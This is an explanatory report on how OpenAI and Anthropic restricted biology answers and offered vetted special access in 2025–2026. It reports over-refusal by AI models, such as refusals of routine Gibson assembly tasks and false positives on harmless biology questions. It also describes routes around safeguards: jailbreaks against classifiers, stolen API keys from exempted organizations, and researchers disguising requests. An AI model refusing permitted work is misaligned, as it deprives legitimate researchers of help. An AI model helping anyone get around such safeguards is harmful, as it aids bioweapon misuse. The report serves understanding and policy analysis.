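# Special access to frontier AI models for life-science research: the developers' programs of 2025

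## Why developers restricted biology answers in 2025

Under special access, the developer of an AI model gives vetted users a version with fewer restrictions on biology than the public gets. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, usually calls this trusted access. The need for it arose in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began to block detailed answers to certain biology questions in their most capable systems. Both companies thought that a model able to help a vaccine laboratory might soon also help someone make a biological weapon, and they chose to restrict answers before they had proof.

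Neither ChatGPT nor Claude is a specialist tool for biologists. Both run on large language models, which learn from vast collections of text, and the scientific papers in those collections teach them virology and genetic engineering along with everything else. By 2025 they had learned a good deal. The Virology Capabilities Test, written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks for help with laboratory protocols that are not working. Human experts scored 22.6% on questions picked to suit their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 42.0% and the reasoning model in GPT-5 scored 41.4%, according to results in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). (A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.)

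Much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves legitimate research but could also help someone make a weapon. OpenAI wrote in its June 2025 post *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that the model abilities useful to a scientist for finding a promising drug or planning an experiment could also help a person with little training recreate a known biological threat. OpenAI added that laboratories and sensitive materials remain hard to get, but that this barrier is not absolute.

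The same models could also assist fraud or hacking, but *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, gives two reasons for singling out biology. A virus used in an attack could spread far beyond its first target, unlike most weapons. Cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have also reduced the practical obstacles that once kept amateurs out. The team classifies biological misuse as a low-probability, high-impact risk and acknowledges that people inside Anthropic disagree about how large the risk is.

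### The two thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, ties the strength of its safeguards to what its models can do. A model crosses the policy's CBRN-3 threshold (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) when it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, make or use such weapons. It then needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which limit the answers it gives users and guard the model itself against theft. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that Anthropic first applied these protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released with it, kept the older and lighter ASL-2 protections.

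OpenAI's counterpart is the High capability level in its Preparedness Framework, which covers models that could give novices with some relevant training enough help to create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI warned in June that its upcoming models would probably reach this level. On 17 July it applied the High safeguards for the first time, to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs code on the user's behalf. On 7 August it applied them to gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model in GPT-5.

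OpenAI and Anthropic both acted as a precaution, without having established that their models had reached the risk threshold. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it was taking a precautionary approach. It used the same words for GPT-5 three weeks later. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic called its own step a "precautionary, provisional action", taken because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger. It left open the option of removing or adjusting the protections if further tests put the model below the threshold.

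Anthropic argued partly that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. The company also wanted practice with the new safeguards before it strictly needed them. OpenAI argued that a series of small improvements could take a model past its High threshold without any one of them looking alarming. Each new model looked only slightly better than the last, and earlier models had already been close to High. In biology, even a small improvement is hard to see in GPT-5. SecureBio tested a version without safeguards and found it broadly similar to o3, which OpenAI had placed below High in June.

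The evidence that these models help amateurs was suggestive but thin. Anthropic's strongest evidence came from a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only ordinary internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The groups with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes. But each group had only eight to ten people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which lists no such trial for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or four other developers. Drafting a good plan also doesn't show that someone could carry it out in a laboratory. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot with real laboratory tasks, using eight participants and basic protocols, and found no sign that Claude helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which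 weakens the argument that a lack of hands-on skill will keep novices out.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the biology tests of eight developers and concluded that they were not strong evidence that language models let amateurs build biological weapons. The tests barely covered physical skill or access to an equipped laboratory, and the developers described many of them in so little detail that readers had to take the results on trust. Epoch AI nevertheless judged Anthropic's precaution largely justified, because the tests did show the risk to be plausible. That judgement seems right, because tests of this kind could fail to rule out a danger but could hardly have confirmed one, and a developer that waited for confirmation would have delayed acting for a long time.

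### How OpenAI sorted biology questions

To define which biology content to restrict, OpenAI built a taxonomy for training its models and for the automated systems that check their answers. It described the three most important categories in July.

| Category | What falls under it | What the public gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weaponization | Help tied to real weapons work, with hardly any legitimate use | A refusal |
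| High-risk dual use | Help that gives real uplift in designing, modifying, propagating, stabilizing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent | At most a high-level answer, without actionable detail |
| Low-risk dual use | General explanations and concepts that would not by themselves equip anyone for laboratory work | The explanation |

The middle row matters most to scientists. Viruses and bacteria are self-replicating agents, and people who develop vaccines or study infections routinely grow and modify them. OpenAI acknowledged this in its definition, which lists vaccines, pharmaceuticals and therapeutic research among the good purposes that the category may include. In its June post, OpenAI had already given virology experiments, immunology and genetic engineering as examples of dual-use requests. It identified step-by-step instructions and help with failed experiments as the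 risky part, though these are also what a working biologist is most likely to want from an assistant.

The category therefore depends on the content of the help, not the purpose of the question. A vaccine researcher and an attacker who ask for the same protocol fall into the same category.

Anthropic similarly sorted uses into three categories: prohibited, potentially permissible but relevant to its threat models, and clearly permissible. It did not publish the contents of those threat models because it feared they might give someone ideas for misuse. It said the range of uses it blocked was narrow. Biologists could use OpenAI's definitions to guess how a question would be classified, but they had much less information to help them do this with Claude.

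### Training, classifiers and bans

Both companies layered several safeguards. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Anthropic calls this "defense in depth." Each layer may be imperfect, but the hope is that the next will stop what it misses. The layers also reflect how the companies expected an attacker to use the models. Anthropic's experts expected a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and OpenAI's analysis found a similar time span, so neither company was mainly trying to withhold a single textbook fact.

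The innermost safeguard is the model's training. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse every weaponization request and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. For GPT-5 it added a method it calls safe completions. Older models learned to sort requests into allowed and forbidden, which works badly when the user's intent is unclear. Safe-completion training focuses on the safety of the answer instead, so the model can explain how a technique works in general and leave out the details needed to carry it out. A biologist is then more likely to get a vague answer instead of a flat refusal.

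Training alone does not prevent every unsafe answer, so the next layer of safeguards has to catch the rest. OpenAI collected difficult prompts from testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety who were trying to extract forbidden material. ChatGPT agent answered 87.9% of these prompts safely, and gpt-5-thinking answered 92.1% safely.

That layer consists of classifiers, separate models that check the conversation and block content they classify as dangerous. OpenAI's version has two tiers. A fast topical classifier detects whether text concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning monitor, which is a slower and more capable model, identifies which category of the taxonomy the text belongs to and therefore whether the user may see it. The system checks the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and the final answer in all traffic to the protected models.

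Anthropic calls its classifiers Constitutional Classifiers. The company wrote out its three categories of use, had a language model generate artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples. The classifiers scan prompts and answers in real time. At first they covered only biological weapons, and as late as September 2025 Anthropic applied them only to the Claude Opus 4 family.

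Some evidence suggests that classifiers of this type are hard to get past. In a public challenge, 339 people got an earlier version to let through an answer to the first of eight forbidden questions, but only four of them got through all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes two limits to this evidence. The questions concerned chemical weapons, and the classifiers Anthropic later put into service may be easier to beat because they were smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms.

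The last layer of safeguards is enforcement against individual users. OpenAI scans conversations for signs that a user is trying to create a biological threat, passes suspicious accounts to human reviewers, bans offenders and tries to stop them from returning under another name. In extreme cases it may inform the police. OpenAI tested the process on two days of traffic from testers it had hired. Every active tester landed in the high-risk queue, and staff banned the accounts. The test showed that the process can detect hostile traffic, but it did not measure how often an honest virologist with a long list of questions would land in the same queue.

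With GPT-5, OpenAI extended this layer to companies that build software on its models, because GPT-5 was the first model under the High safeguards that it sold through its API. OpenAI may ask such a company to attach an identifier to each end user, so that OpenAI can block one user without cutting off the rest, and may withdraw access if the company declines. It may also hold back an answer until the monitor has finished. It screens outputs for dangerous biology even when a customer's contract forbids it to store the customer's data. A biotech firm with an in-house research tool built on GPT-5 would have faced these rules as well as the blocks.

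OpenAI also tested the layers together. Contractors with technical backgrounds outside biology took two quizzes on dangerous biological agents, one with search engines and the other with both search engines and ChatGPT agent. On one subject, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it; on the other, it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect and found none, but the study could have missed a modest one.

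### False positives and other costs

Anthropic and OpenAI both said their safeguards would wrongly block some harmless requests, known as false positives. Anthropic called these inevitable in any classifier system but expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. OpenAI wrote that its policy errs on the conservative side and was more likely to refuse too much than too little.

OpenAI also reported numbers for recall and precision. Recall is the share of the material a classifier should flag that it does flag, and precision is the share of flagged material that it was right to flag. A developer can usually increase one by accepting less of the other. OpenAI said it had prioritized recall, which meant sometimes blocking safe uses.

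The topical classifier has a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737, so it misses 4% of biology, and about a quarter of what it labels biology is something else. This mislabeling affects users little, because the classifier blocks nothing and only sends text to the monitor.

The reasoning monitor has a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647. If a test set held 1,000 items that biology experts had marked as dangerous, the monitor would catch 838 of them and miss 162. It would flag about 1,295 items in total, and about 457 of those, or 35%, would be harmless.

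The share of blocked biology questions on ChatGPT that are innocent could be higher or lower than the third found in OpenAI's test. OpenAI made the test set hard by using attacks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Everyday questions are easier to judge, which would reduce the share of blocks that are mistakes. But dangerous questions are also presumably much rarer in everyday use, which could raise that share sharply. Suppose 1,000 of a million biology conversations are dangerous, and a monitor catches 838 of those and wrongly flags just 1% of the others. It would stop nearly 10,000 harmless conversations, and more than nine in ten of its blocks would be mistakes, yet 99% of harmless conversations would go through. The published figures are not enough to determine the share in real traffic, and OpenAI added no new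 ones in August. GPT-5 used the same classifiers, so OpenAI reprinted the July results without further tests.

The experts' "dangerous" label covers both weaponization and dual-use content that gives real uplift, a category that includes vaccine work. Some of the 838 answers correctly flagged as dangerous could therefore be responses to researchers' legitimate questions. OpenAI's definitions don't treat these as false positives, so none of the accuracy figures count them as errors.

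Sixteen testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety sent OpenAI 179 reports on ChatGPT agent, 25 of which described over-refusal, where the model seemed needlessly cautious in a safe biological conversation. The testers were told to look for unsafe answers and noted over-refusals along the way, so 25 in 179 doesn't measure how often over-refusal happens. SecureBio found that gpt-5-thinking, with its safeguards on, refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer, practical tasks. One task was to automate Gibson assembly, a routine method for joining pieces of DNA. SecureBio designs such tasks to probe for hazardous abilities, and OpenAI may well have wanted the refusals, but ordinary cloning laboratories use the same procedure.

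Anthropic's figures are less complete. When it tested how fast it could retrain its classifiers against new attacks, false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that more examples of harmless advanced biology in the training data would probably fix this. These rates come from an experiment, not from Claude's daily traffic. Before release, Anthropic also checked that the classifiers covered enough biology, and found that they blocked either the question or the model's answer for 72.3% of the items in the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic reported this as a measure of coverage, but a virologist could fairly read it as a sign that the classifiers block help with legitimate research, because the test is about getting laboratory protocols to work and excludes some of the clearly hazardous material.

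According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 refused only 0.07% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. This is the most favourable figure but the least useful here, because the prompts covered subjects ranging from storing ammunition to spotting forced labour. The table also omits the model with its ASL-3 safeguards on, although the matching table for harmful prompts includes it.

Better classifiers would reduce the 457, but they would not help a vaccine researcher whose question the monitor has correctly classified as high-risk dual use. She differs from an attacker in her employer, her laboratory's security and her reason for asking, and a classifier with access only to the conversation cannot verify any of these. Somebody has to check them outside the chat. Anthropic took on this work through its classifier exemptions for vetted organizations, and OpenAI through its Life Science Research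 Special Access Program.

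## Anthropic's classifier exemptions for vetted organizations

Anthropic exempts organizations that pass its checks from some of the classifiers that restrict other customers' use of Claude. It described these exemptions in the present tense in both of the reports it published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In its safeguards report, Anthropic stated that it allows some users to reach models whose output the classifiers don't restrict. It also mentioned outside firms that look for stolen credentials from "organizations with exemptions." By the company's own account, exemptions were already in operation in the month the classifiers went live. Anthropic named no exempt organization, so outsiders could not confirm this independently.

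### What Anthropic's policy required

The exemptions originate in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which allows but does not require them. Before Anthropic can release a model under ASL-3, the model's safeguards must meet seven criteria, one of which concerns trusted users. Anthropic must establish when it may share a version of the model with reduced safeguards, and must demonstrate that other controls provide "equivalent levels of assurance." The policy suggests some combination of vetting, secure access controls, monitoring, log retention and incident response procedures.

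That equivalence test is important because the policy's main test doesn't cover exempted customers. The main test requires Anthropic to red-team a model, with testers playing the part of attackers, and show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. But it applies only to "generally accessible systems," which don't include a model with its classifiers switched off for a few customers.

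Anthropic's published answer to the equivalence test is short. In an appendix that matches each criterion to its evidence, Anthropic cited a two-sentence section on access controls. There, Anthropic states that some users with legitimate business needs can use models without the classifier restrictions, and that it vets these users manually. It argues that the exemptions are safe later in the report, in a single paragraph on how someone might abuse them. In the companion report, Anthropic claimed to have met only the first half of the criterion, which concerns establishing who qualifies. The public safeguards report is redacted, so Anthropic may have a fuller, unpublished argument.

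Anthropic said it offered exemptions because blanket restrictions might hinder legitimate dual-use work. The exemptions are also part of its argument that its classifiers will withstand jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. The more people look for jailbreaks, the more will become public. Anthropic argued that few people would have a motive to look, partly because users with legitimate work that the classifiers block "can apply for exceptions." The exemptions can reduce that motive only if the blocked scientists know they can apply.

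### How an organization got an exemption

Anthropic stated five conditions across the two reports and defined none of them in detail.

| Condition | What Anthropic left open |
| --- | --- |
| An established relationship with Anthropic | How long it must have lasted, and whether a new customer can qualify |
| A legitimate organization | What evidence proves legitimacy |
| Basic security measures | Which measures, and whether Anthropic inspects them or takes the applicant's word |
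| A history of complying with the usage policy | How long a history, and whether earlier blocks count against the applicant |
| A legitimate business need | Whether university or public-health research counts as business |

The first and fourth conditions favour existing customers. A large drug company that had used Claude for a year without incident could easily meet both, while a university virology group that had never used Claude would have no relationship and no history, even if it had a greater need for detailed answers. Anthropic also says that blocked users can apply, which sounds more open than these conditions, and neither report reconciles the two.

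A vaccine company that already uses Claude can ask Anthropic for an exemption if the classifiers keep blocking its questions about growing a virus. Anthropic's staff then manually check whether the company is what it claims to be, how it protects its systems, and whether it has kept to the usage policy. If it passes, it can receive what Anthropic called "targeted exemptions from certain classifier actions." The word "targeted" suggests that Anthropic lifts only the blocks that interfere with the company's work. In the safeguards report's broader wording, the classifiers don't restrict an exempted user's output. The two descriptions may refer to the same practice, but neither specifies whether an exemption applies to one method, one family of viruses or everything the classifiers cover.

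An exemption applies only to the classifiers. Neither report mentions giving exempted customers a model without Claude's training to refuse harmful requests, so the model itself might still refuse some of the vaccine company's requests.

Anthropic continues to monitor exempted customers for compliance with its usage policy. For its users in general, it runs what it calls offline monitoring, in which slower, more accurate systems review conversations after they end, within limits set by privacy and data-retention rules. Anthropic reserves the right to turn the real-time classifiers back on if it finds possible misuse or finds that a customer is working outside the scope of its exemption. It did not describe a notice period or a hearing for the customer.

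In the two reports, Anthropic did not name the exempted organizations, say how many there were, or list the biology that an exemption unlocks. It also did not disclose how many applicants it turned down, what reasons it gave them, or whether they could appeal, and it gave no address or form for applications. Anthropic did not mention exemptions in the main text of its public announcement of ASL-3.

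Anthropic's help pages also offered little guidance to biologists whose requests were blocked. In June 2025, a search for "bio" in the Anthropic help center returned the bounty program for reporting jailbreaks and a grant scheme called AI for Science, but the results shown included no application page for exemptions. This is weak evidence that there was no way to apply, since a customer could have applied through an account manager. AI for Science gives researchers free credits for the standard models, and Anthropic states that it includes no access to non-standard models and no exemption from the usage policy.

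### Could an attacker use an exemption?

In its safeguards report, Anthropic considered seven ways someone might get sustained help from Claude with a weapon. One was to exploit an exemption: an attacker could win approval as a trusted customer or take advantage of a customer that already had approval, for example by stealing its API key. An API key is a string of characters that identifies a customer's account in each request, so anyone who has the key can pose as the customer. Anthropic judged this route unlikely overall. It relied on its vetting, security requirements for exempted customers, monitoring of their use of the model, and outside firms that search for leaked keys. It asked those firms to look in particular for markets selling keys from exempted organizations.

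The vetting is the most convincing part of the exemption policy. The novices whom Anthropic wanted to stop would struggle to pass as a real organization with a clean record as an Anthropic customer. Someone who already works at an exempted laboratory could get access more easily. All of Anthropic's stated conditions concern the organization, and neither report describes checks on individual users. A trained virologist with bad intentions would presumably gain less from Claude than a novice, but laboratories also employ people with less training, such as students, technicians and IT staff.

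Stolen keys are a harder problem. A firm that watches black markets can find a key offered for sale, but probably not one that a thief keeps for himself. Detecting that kind of theft depends on monitoring usage, which is least informative for exempted customers. Dozens of detailed questions about growing viruses over several weeks would be unusual for an ordinary account but normal for an exempted vaccine company.

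A stolen exemption would also be more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak. Anthropic's confidence in its classifiers rests partly on evidence that jailbreaks which get past them usually produce less detailed answers. It also expected highly effective public jailbreaks to exist on no more than one day in five. A key from an exempted organization would avoid both limits, because there is no classifier to evade where the exemption applies, and the key works until someone cancels it. The model's own training would still be an obstacle, but a weak one. Anthropic wrote that many well-known jailbreaks defeat the refusals of most current models without such classifiers.

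Anthropic's experts believe a novice would need guidance for weeks or months. If so, monitoring that takes several days to detect a stolen key would still interrupt the project early, which is the strongest point in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic also treats leaked credentials from exempted organizations as a sign that its safety argument may need revising. If the change is serious enough, its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

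Anthropic's conclusion seems reasonable for a handful of well-run customers but becomes harder to accept as the number grows. If each exempted organization had a 1% chance per year of losing a key, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be about 10% with ten organizations and about 87% with 200. The odds of a catastrophe would be lower, because a lost key would still have to reach someone who wanted a weapon. The number of exempted organizations therefore matters to the argument, but it is undisclosed.

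Anthropic also reported far more thorough testing of its classifiers than of its exemptions. It reported no test of the vetting comparable to its public challenge, such as hiring testers to apply under false identities, and it did not say how many keys, if any, had leaked. "Unlikely" is therefore the judgement of the company that runs the vetting.

In 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic found suspicious requests coming through a platform that serves many life-science researchers, among them virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. The researchers had disguised the purpose of their work to avoid triggering Claude's safeguards. One reportedly wanted help with a grant proposal to genetically modify the chikungunya virus. Anthropic's detection of the requests counts in favour of its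 monitoring, but the customer it could most easily have vetted was the platform rather than the researchers using it. A single biology request can look proper while contributing to a dangerous project, so even a careful reviewer may need to see weeks of a customer's traffic to recognize a problem.

### From exemptions to a verification program

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had given rise to the exemptions. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) counted its classifiers among the old version's successes and called the May 2025 safeguards report a "proto-Risk Report," after the Risk Reports it would now publish every three to six months. It didn't mention the exemptions in the announcement. Under the new policy, outside experts will review a Risk Report with few or no redactions in certain circumstances. They might be able to check how the exemptions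 work in practice, but Anthropic said that its models at the time didn't yet require external review.

A larger change came in June 2026, when Anthropic released one model under two names. Everyone could use Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas, and that it went first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Biologists had to wait for a broader trusted access program, which Anthropic promised without a clear timeline, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

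Meanwhile, the public model's biology restrictions had become broader than those of 2025. Anthropic chose to start Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier because a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from internal and external experts, which mostly helped people with simple questions. By September, the safeguards stepped in 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, but dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Working biologists at least got an answer, which was better than the outright block of 2025, but the broader restrictions gave many more of them a reason to want special access.

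Anthropic offered scientists lower prices before it offered most of them the stronger model. In August, it opened a discounted team plan to principal investigators at academic and nonprofit institutions, who had to verify their position. Biologists and chemists on this plan still had to use Opus-class models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*.

In September 2026, Anthropic named the successor to the exemptions, the Life Sciences Verification Program, in *Made with Fable 5.1*. The program gives vetted professionals Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research and development, while all other safeguards stay on. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants, whom it didn't name. At that point, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations. Cyberdefenders could already register interest through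 a form, but Anthropic told scientists only that it expected to open enrollment soon. It didn't say what had happened to the organizations exempted in 2025 or whether they were among the participants.

In the reports of May 2025, Anthropic alone decides which organizations to exempt. In 2026 it was coordinating with the US government on which domestic and foreign organizations could come next, so a laboratory that builds its work around special access now depends on both. Anthropic had already learned that such a program can stop without warning to customers when Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time under export controls. It restored the model to a set of US organizations after the government approved, according to the list of announcements on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

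By late November 2026, Anthropic had publicly invited life-science researchers to apply through the verification program for Mythos 5.2, the newest version. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. In the 2025 reports, it had given no retention period for exempted customers. For companies with confidential drug programs, Anthropic was preparing a system that would run the monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system arrived, eligible customers of the parallel cybersecurity program could keep an existing arrangement under which Anthropic stores none of their data, but Anthropic announced no such allowance for life scientists.

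It is hard to tell how much a researcher loses by staying outside the program. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the public model's safeguards, but 0.7 points is well within the error margin of 3.5 to 4.5 points that it gave for earlier models on the same benchmark. The loss is probably greater in laboratory biology. One test is the design of binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body, which is the first step towards many drugs. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on it, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Anthropic didn't include the public models' scores with their safeguards on, which an ordinary biologist would want to see.

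Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which applies to all users, now mentions the program as well. It states that people whose dual-use work triggers the safeguards may apply for adjusted ones, subject to each program's eligibility criteria. It also states that being blocked is not in itself a violation, which should reassure researchers who worry that past blocks will count against them.

The policy could still be a problem for a vetted virologist because it forbids users to modify or test biological agents to adjust their transmissibility, virulence or resistance to medical countermeasures. Vaccine researchers sometimes do such work for defensive reasons. The rule appears under a heading about weapons, so Anthropic may not mean it to apply to them. But the weapons section has no sentence for biology like the one in the hacking section, which expressly permits authorized security research and directs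 readers to the cybersecurity program. A participant would need to get a written answer from Anthropic.

The cybersecurity program also shows that Anthropic can publish detailed access rules. *Real-time cyber safeguards*, a help page updated in October 2026, describes the access tiers, the steps for each cloud service and the data retention rule. A customer's administrator can assign access to particular workspaces instead of the whole company, which limits how many employees have it. People who use Claude through another company's platform apply for access themselves, so the platform's approval doesn't automatically extend to all its users. The same arrangement in biology would address part of the weakness that the virologists' disguised requests exposed.

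There has been little independent scrutiny on the biology side. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of how Anthropic judged that model's chemical and biological risk, found no disclosed third-party assessment for chemical and biological weapons, although Anthropic's own evidence there was largely subjective. It notes that Anthropic did give third parties a near-final version to examine for several other dangers, such as risks from the model's autonomy. Outsiders also cannot yet judge the vetting, because Anthropic does not name the participants on its page for Mythos 5.2 or give the number of organizations that have applied or been accepted.

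## Anthropic's Claude for Life Sciences and its partners

Anthropic kept the names of its exempted organizations private, but it named several drug companies that used Claude as ordinary customers. On 20 October 2025 it launched Claude for Life Sciences, a commercial set of tools and support services for companies' researchers, clinical coordinators and regulatory staff. Special access changes which biology questions a model will answer, while a commercial product may only make the model more useful for a company's work. Anthropic did not say that buying Claude for Life Sciences relaxed any biology safeguard.

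The launch was Anthropic's first formal entry into the life sciences, according to CNBC's *Anthropic launches Claude Life Sciences to give researchers an AI efficiency boost* (2025). Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of biology and life sciences, told CNBC that the company wanted "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life-science work to run on Claude, as already happened with coding.

### What Anthropic sold

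The product ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mainline model that Anthropic had released in September and called its most capable. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic takes aim at biotech with Claude for Life Sciences* (2025) described the launch as a customization of Anthropic's most powerful model. But Anthropic's own announcement, *Claude for Life Sciences*, mentions no separate version trained for biology. Anthropic added tools and support to its general model, whereas OpenAI would introduce a specialized biology model in 2026.

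Most of the additions were connectors, which let Claude use other software and databases directly. With the Benchling connector, Claude can answer questions about a laboratory's experiments and link back to the notebooks and records. PubMed supplies millions of biomedical articles and clinical studies, and Scholar Gateway supplies peer-reviewed work through the publisher Wiley. BioRender offers a library of scientific figures and icons. Scientists can share and analyse data together on Synapse.org, and the 10x Genomics connector lets them analyse single cells and tissue samples with plain-language requests.

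Anthropic also developed single-cell-rna-qc, a skill that checks the quality of single-cell RNA sequencing data. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that Claude can follow for a particular task. The sequencing data show which genes are active in each of thousands of cells, some of which are usually damaged and distort the results unless someone filters them out. A bioinformatician would normally write code to do this. With the skill, Claude applies the best practices of scverse, a group of open-source tools for such data. Customers could also write their own skills, and Anthropic promised them a library of prompts and help from its specialists.

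Suppose a team has tested a drug candidate on immune cells and recorded the experiment in Benchling. When a scientist asks for a report, Claude uses the connector to find the relevant notebook entries and results. If the team has also supplied single-cell data, Claude can run the quality-control skill before analysing them. It then searches PubMed for earlier findings and drafts the report, with links to the Benchling records it used. It can also use BioRender to put a figure into a set of slides. Anthropic showed a similar sequence in a launch video, which went from data analysis and a literature review to a finished presentation.

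The links to the original records let a scientist check each result against the experiment behind it. She still has to do the checking and know whether Claude left out an experiment that went badly.

### Customers, suppliers and consultants

The organizations associated with the launch had very different relationships with Anthropic.

| Role | Organizations | What they contributed or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
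| Customers | Sanofi, Novo Nordisk, AbbVie, Genmab | Used Claude in their own businesses |
| Research institutions | Broad Institute, Stanford University | Academic and nonprofit research |
| Software and data sources | Benchling, BioRender, PubMed, Wiley, Synapse.org, 10x Genomics | Tools or data that Claude could reach through connectors |
| Consulting and technology firms | Caylent, Deloitte, Accenture, KPMG, PwC, Quantium, Slalom, Tribe AI, Turing | Help for companies adopting Claude |
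| Cloud partners | AWS, Google Cloud | Marketplaces where customers could buy the product |

The customers reported mostly on office work and software. In Anthropic's *Advancing Claude in healthcare and the life sciences* (2026), Emmanuel Frenehard, Sanofi's chief digital officer, wrote that most of the company's employees used Claude daily. Most Sanofi employees presumably don't work at a laboratory bench, however. Genmab said on the same page that it expected the partnership to free its staff for more valuable work. Maginative's *Anthropic Launches Claude for Life Sciences with Benchling, PubMed Integration* concluded from the Sanofi and Novo Nordisk examples that companies were using Claude widely for administrative tasks.

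This helps explain how Anthropic could seek drug companies as customers while restricting Claude's answers about biology. A company can save a lot of time on trial documents, regulatory submissions and computer code without asking how to grow a virus. The safeguards would be a much bigger problem for its virologists.

Deloitte, one of the firms that would help life-science companies adopt Claude, had also worked with SecureBio and Signature Science on tests of whether Claude could help someone acquire a dangerous virus.

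### Protocol QA and the ten-minute document

Anthropic's main performance figure came from Protocol QA, a test of how well a model understands laboratory protocols. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the human baseline and 0.74 for the older Sonnet 4. The test is multiple-choice, so a high score doesn't show that Claude could write a sound protocol from scratch or notice that a cell culture looks unhealthy.

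Protocol QA is part of LAB-Bench, a public set of biology tests by the research organization FutureHouse. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5, the company also used four LAB-Bench tasks to assess whether the model could help people obtain or misuse biological weapons. Its warning threshold was human-level performance on all four, and Sonnet 4.5 reached that level on three. Almost any improvement to the product would therefore strengthen Anthropic's own case for restrictions.

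The comparison with Sonnet 4 also makes the improvement look larger than it would have been for some customers. In the system card, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.1 on protocol questions and slightly worse on molecular cloning. A laboratory already using Opus 4.1 could have expected little change on such tasks, though it would have gained the new connectors.

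The claim that attracted more attention was that Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the time for clinical study documentation from more than ten weeks to ten minutes, which Buntz (2025), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*, reported from Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic was publicizing its own customer's result, and no independent evaluator measured it. The two times may also cover different things. Ten weeks could include waiting for colleagues to supply data and approve drafts, while ten minutes sounds like the time Claude needs to produce a draft that somebody must still check. Without the checking time and the error rate, it's impossible to say how much work Novo Nordisk saved.

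Udinmwen (2026) later reported a more modest reduction of 89% in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, which would turn ten weeks into just under eight days. The two claims don't contradict each other, since reviewing a document is a different task from drafting one, but 89% is a more plausible guide to the time saved when people remain part of the process.

Even saving the full ten weeks would shorten a ten-year drug development program by only about 2%, although a company prepares many documents and could save time on several of them. According to Dataconomy, Kauderer-Abrams acknowledged the larger limit that AI cannot shorten clinical trials, which follow strict protocols and timelines. He expected AI to help most with data analysis, comparisons and regulatory paperwork.

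### Did buying the product relax a biology safeguard?

Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Sonnet 4.5 as a precaution, as it had with Claude Opus 4. This time it relied on automated tests and ran no new trials with human participants and no expert red-teaming for biology. In those tests, Sonnet 4.5 was about as capable as the Opus models Anthropic had already restricted, and more capable on some virology tasks.

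The decision affected the kind of customer Anthropic was now trying to attract. A biotech company that moved from Sonnet 4, which ran under ASL-2, to Sonnet 4.5 got a better model but also stricter biology filters.

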